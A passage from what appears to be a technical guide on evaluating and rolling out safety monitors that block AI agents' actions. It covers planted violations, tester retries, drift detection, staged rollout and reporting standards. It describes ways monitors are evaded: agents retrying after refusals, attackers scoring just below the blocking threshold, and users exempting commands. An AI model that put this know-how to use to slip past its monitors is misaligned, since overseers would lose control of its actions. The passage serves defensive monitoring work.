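A team that turns the monitor off should stay in its assigned group for the analysis. Dropping it would remove the users with the most false blocks and make the monitor look better. The operator also needs a measure of harm that works the same way in both groups and doesn't come from the monitor, such as incident reports or automatic checks of the finished work.

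### Planted violations and informed testers

Planting known violations is the most practical way to measure a monitor's catch rate when real violations are rare. The operator adds dangerous actions to the monitor's input and counts how many it flags. With about 140 planted actions, a measured catch rate of 90% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The operator has to send any planted action the monitor misses to a dummy tool instead of the real one.

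The operator also has to keep planted violations out of the ordinary figures. Wu found that automated tests had been adding made-up failures to the observer's live history, about three a day for roughly two months.

The result depends heavily on which violations the operator plants. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one monitor missed from under 1% to 23% of staged violations, depending on how the researchers produced them. Wu's fixed rules caught all six test cases based on past incidents and none of four new kinds. A planted set is therefore more useful for noticing that a monitor has got worse than for estimating its real catch rate. But even for that purpose, a fixed set can't show how attackers have changed their methods.

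To measure a monitor that is already blocking, the operator needs testers who see the same refusals a real user would and can try again. One group could learn immediately whether each attempt succeeded, while another could submit all its attempts before getting any results. The difference in their success rates would show how much the refusals help an attacker. These rates depend on the testers' skill and the time they have, so they don't predict how often real attacks will succeed.

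### Telling the gate's effects from ordinary drift

Error rates also change for reasons unrelated to blocking, such as new tools or new projects. The simplest way to isolate the effect of blocking is to leave a random group of teams in logging mode, if the operator can accept the harm from actions that blocking would have stopped. Suppose the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.9% in teams with blocking and from 0.5% to 0.6% in the others. Blocking then accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of the rise and ordinary drift for about 0.1.

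Gower-Winter and colleagues use "performative drift" to mean changes caused by a model's own predictions, and they devised an early method for detecting it. Their detector, CheckerBoard, replaces some of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It predicts "yes" for cases in some ranges of a feature and "no" for the rest, then swaps the two answers after a set period. If predictions affect which cases arrive next, the mix of cases should shift each time the pattern swaps, whereas ordinary drift usually wouldn't follow that schedule.

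Standard drift detectors can't distinguish performative drift from other drift. A detector that flags rising error rates missed performative drift completely, because the feedback in these simulations could make the model more accurate.

CheckerBoard would be hard to use on a gate. It requires deliberately wrong predictions, so the operator would have to allow some dangerous actions and block some harmless ones. It also has to start before the people affected have finished adapting, because after that there is no more change to detect. It failed completely on credit card data in which 0.172% of payments were fraudulent, close to the 0.2% base rate in the invented example. The researchers added the feedback to all their data artificially, so they haven't shown that the method works on a deployed system.

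Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a simpler test for whether a prediction changes the outcome of the case it concerns. It assigns "yes" or "no" to cases at random and compares the outcomes. If the outcome occurs with probability a after one prediction and b after the other, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

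The constant sets the usual 5% significance level. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a refusal makes the agent's next action more likely to be flagged. If the flag rate is 30% after a refusal and 10% otherwise, the formula gives 31 cases per group. For a rare harm that falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, it gives about 11,500 per group. Samples of this size have only about an even chance of detecting the effect, so they are too small for planning. An 80% chance requires roughly twice as many cases.

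An operator who can't randomize may still be able to estimate the effect of blocking by comparing actions near the threshold. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that records from a fixed rule generally can't separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features behind it. One exception is when the prediction takes only a few values while the outcome otherwise varies smoothly with the features. A blocking monitor can fit this exception because its decision jumps from allow to block at a single score. If actions scoring just above and just below the threshold are otherwise similar, a sudden difference in what agents do next is probably due to the refusal. This method only requires recording every score, but its estimate applies only near the threshold, and it fails if attackers have learned to score just below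 it.

Medical researchers have tried monitoring only the patients whom a model's warning didn't affect. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers this for a sepsis model, where treatment hides what would have happened under standard care. For a gate, this would mean studying only allowed actions, which excludes everything above the threshold. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) concludes that a team must define what it is monitoring in terms of cause and effect before it chooses its data. For a gate, "harm with blocking on" and "harm if nothing were blocked" are different targets, and no single log contains both.

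*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the process changed and finds that different causes produce different patterns in simulated data. This might eventually help an operator diagnose drift without experimenting on users, but the operator would first need a good causal model of those users.

### From logging to blocking in stages

These methods work best in sequence, with each stage limiting the harm that the next one could do.

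| Stage | What to record | What should halt the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Logging for everyone | Scores, the timing of each harm, saved states, and baseline attempts and harms per episode | A false positive that keeps recurring and has no fix |
| Reruns with the gate on | Harm and task success after refusals | Harm might exceed the declared ceiling, or task success might fall below the floor |
| Blocking for a random 10% of teams | Attempts per episode, repeated refusals, bypass rate, and harms executed per episode | More harm than the reruns predicted, or a rise in repeated refusals from week to week |
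| Blocking for half of the teams | The same figures for both halves, plus results from informed testers | A higher bypass rate with blocking than without it, or an evasion that testers can easily repeat |
| Blocking for everyone | The same figures, plus reviewed refusals and planted violations | A planted violation that the gate used to block gets through |

The bypass rate is the share of actions the monitor should check but doesn't, because users have exempted them or turned the monitor off. An increase should stop the rollout even if the measured error rates are falling, since opt-outs alone can lower those rates.

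Averages over all episodes can hide retries. If the invented 100,000 actions make up 2,000 episodes, the 589 retries raise the average only from 50 attempts per episode to 50.3. Repeated refusals show the retries more clearly, since they make up 362 of the 1,041 refusals, or 35%. Executed harms show the effect most clearly. The rate predicted from the log is 10 per 1,000 episodes with blocking, but retries raise it to 23.5.

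This difference takes time to detect in a small first stage. With 10% of the teams, or 200 episodes a week, the forecast from the log is two harms in the first week, and retries raise the expected number to about five. Those numbers are too close to tell apart. Over eight weeks, they become 16 and about 38. Assuming harms are independent, a rule to halt at 25 harms would trigger only about 2% of the time if the forecast were right, and almost always if the retries happened.

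An operator can halt the rollout without turning the gate off. In the example, harm with blocking is more than twice the forecast, but returning to logging would raise it much further, to 100 per 1,000 episodes. The operator could instead stop adding teams and switch to a stopping gate, which rules out retries within an episode. Returning to logging makes more sense if the main problem is false blocks.

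The operator should write down these limits before seeing the results, as Wu did. Wu would take the observer out of shadow mode only if no systematic false positive remained unfixed, the observer had either made a confirmed detection or gone a period without flags, and it cost almost nothing on days without flags. Wu could return it to shadow mode by changing one setting. The conditions protected well against noise, but they allowed Wu to activate an observer that had never caught a real failure in live use.

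Preparing for the switch also revealed that the observer never loaded the file containing its mode setting, so it would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. Wu fixed this, but on the day of the switch another fault kept the verdicts from affecting the quality scores, even though the reports showed that they did. A disconnected observer has no effect, just like one that finds no violations, so an operator should plant a violation immediately after every switch and check that the gate blocks it.

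### What to report

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting results from monitors like these, in four parts:

- The rules the monitor enforces, the facts it can check reliably, and the information it trusts.
- The target miss rate and false-block rate, instead of only an overall accuracy score such as AUC.
- Whether the agent can see that the gate blocked it, with paired reruns that could reveal a change in behavior.
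- The data used to set the threshold, the reasons to expect that later cases will resemble it, and the allowance for attackers who disguise their actions.

Ray's results show why AUC isn't enough. Gemma 2 9B had a respectable AUC of 0.81 on a fixed list of requests and attack goals, but it blocked 78% of the harmless items when Ray set its threshold to keep the miss rate below 10%.

Paired reruns are the only requirement that logging-mode figures can't meet. If the reruns show that agents react to the gate, Ray considers the results valid for the gates tested, but not as a guide to the best possible gate. The standard doesn't require operators to report what share of actions the monitor checks. A monitor could satisfy all four parts while users exempt half of their commands from it, so an operator should also report the bypass rate.
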